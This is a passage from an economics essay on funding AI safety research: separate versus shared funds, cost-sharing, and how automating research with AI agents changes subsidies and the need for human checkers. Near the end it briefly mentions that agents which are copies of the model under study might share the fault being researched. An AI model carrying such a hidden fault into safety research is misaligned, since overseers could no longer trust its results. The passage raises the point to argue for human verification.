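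Tinbergen's rule, that each policy goal needs its own instrument, is a weaker argument for separate budgets than it seems. A single fund can pursue both safety and sales if ministers say how much of one they would give up for the other. They rarely do, because a published figure would be awkward to defend. With separate budgets, they have to make roughly the same choice publicly each year when they decide how much each fund gets.

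The drawback is that separate funds can both reject a good project. For example, a project might need a public payment of 6 and bring a net gain of 5 in safety and 5 in growth. If each fund requires a gain of at least 1 in its own area per unit it spends, neither will pay the full 6, although the total gain is 10. Letting the funds split the payment solves this, because each then pays 3 for a gain of 5.

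Two funds with a rule for sharing costs therefore seem better than one fund with two goals, at least once there is enough money to justify two sets of staff. For a programme of a few million pounds a year, a second office would be wasteful. A single fund with a fixed minimum for work with no likely buyer would bring much of the same benefit, as long as the manager couldn't move that money when sales were disappointing.

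### When AI systems do some of the research

All these calculations assume that research costs what it does today. Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated safety research is a reason to consider how they would change if AI systems took over much of the work. A grant would pay for fewer salaries and more computing, but the effect on which projects deserve grants could be larger.

Suppose automation halves the cost of both A and B, from 10 to 5, and doesn't change their benefits. B's private return is 7, so its developer, like C's, would now fund it without a subsidy. A's private return is only 1, so its minimum subsidy would fall from 9 to 4. Its net gain per unit of public money would rise to about 4.8, the highest on the list.

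Automation may well help B more than A. An AI agent can try thousands of versions of a testing tool and keep the one that finds the most planted faults, but nobody has a comparable way to score theories of how AI systems acquire goals. If only B becomes cheaper, A still needs a subsidy of 9 and B still needs none, so public money should move towards A in this case too. The exception is when automation also makes results easier to copy. If this cut B's private return from 7 to 4, B would still need a subsidy of 1.

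Spending on computing also reduces the waste caused by a shortage of researchers. If researchers are so scarce that only 20% of new salary money buys additional work, putting half of the new money into computing raises the share that buys additional work or computing to about 60%.

People still have to check the results when AI agents run experiments. A project with eight months of experiments and two months of checking takes ten months. If agents do the experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 months, which is less than four times as fast, and checking fills most of that time. Cutting the salary budget in proportion to the work that agents take over would be a mistake, because people who can tell a real safety result from a merely plausible one become more valuable. They matter especially if the agents are copies of the model under study, because the copies might have the fault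 that the research is meant to find.

The shift also changes who receives the money. A university that spends most of its grant on access to advanced models passes much of it to the companies that sell them, and the same agents can speed up those companies' capability research. Gan's model includes that trade-off, but a public funder has no control over how a developer divides its computing. The funder can ask developers to supply computing for safety grants at cost. It can also let research teams move money between salaries and computing during a project, since nobody can predict the right mix two years ahead.
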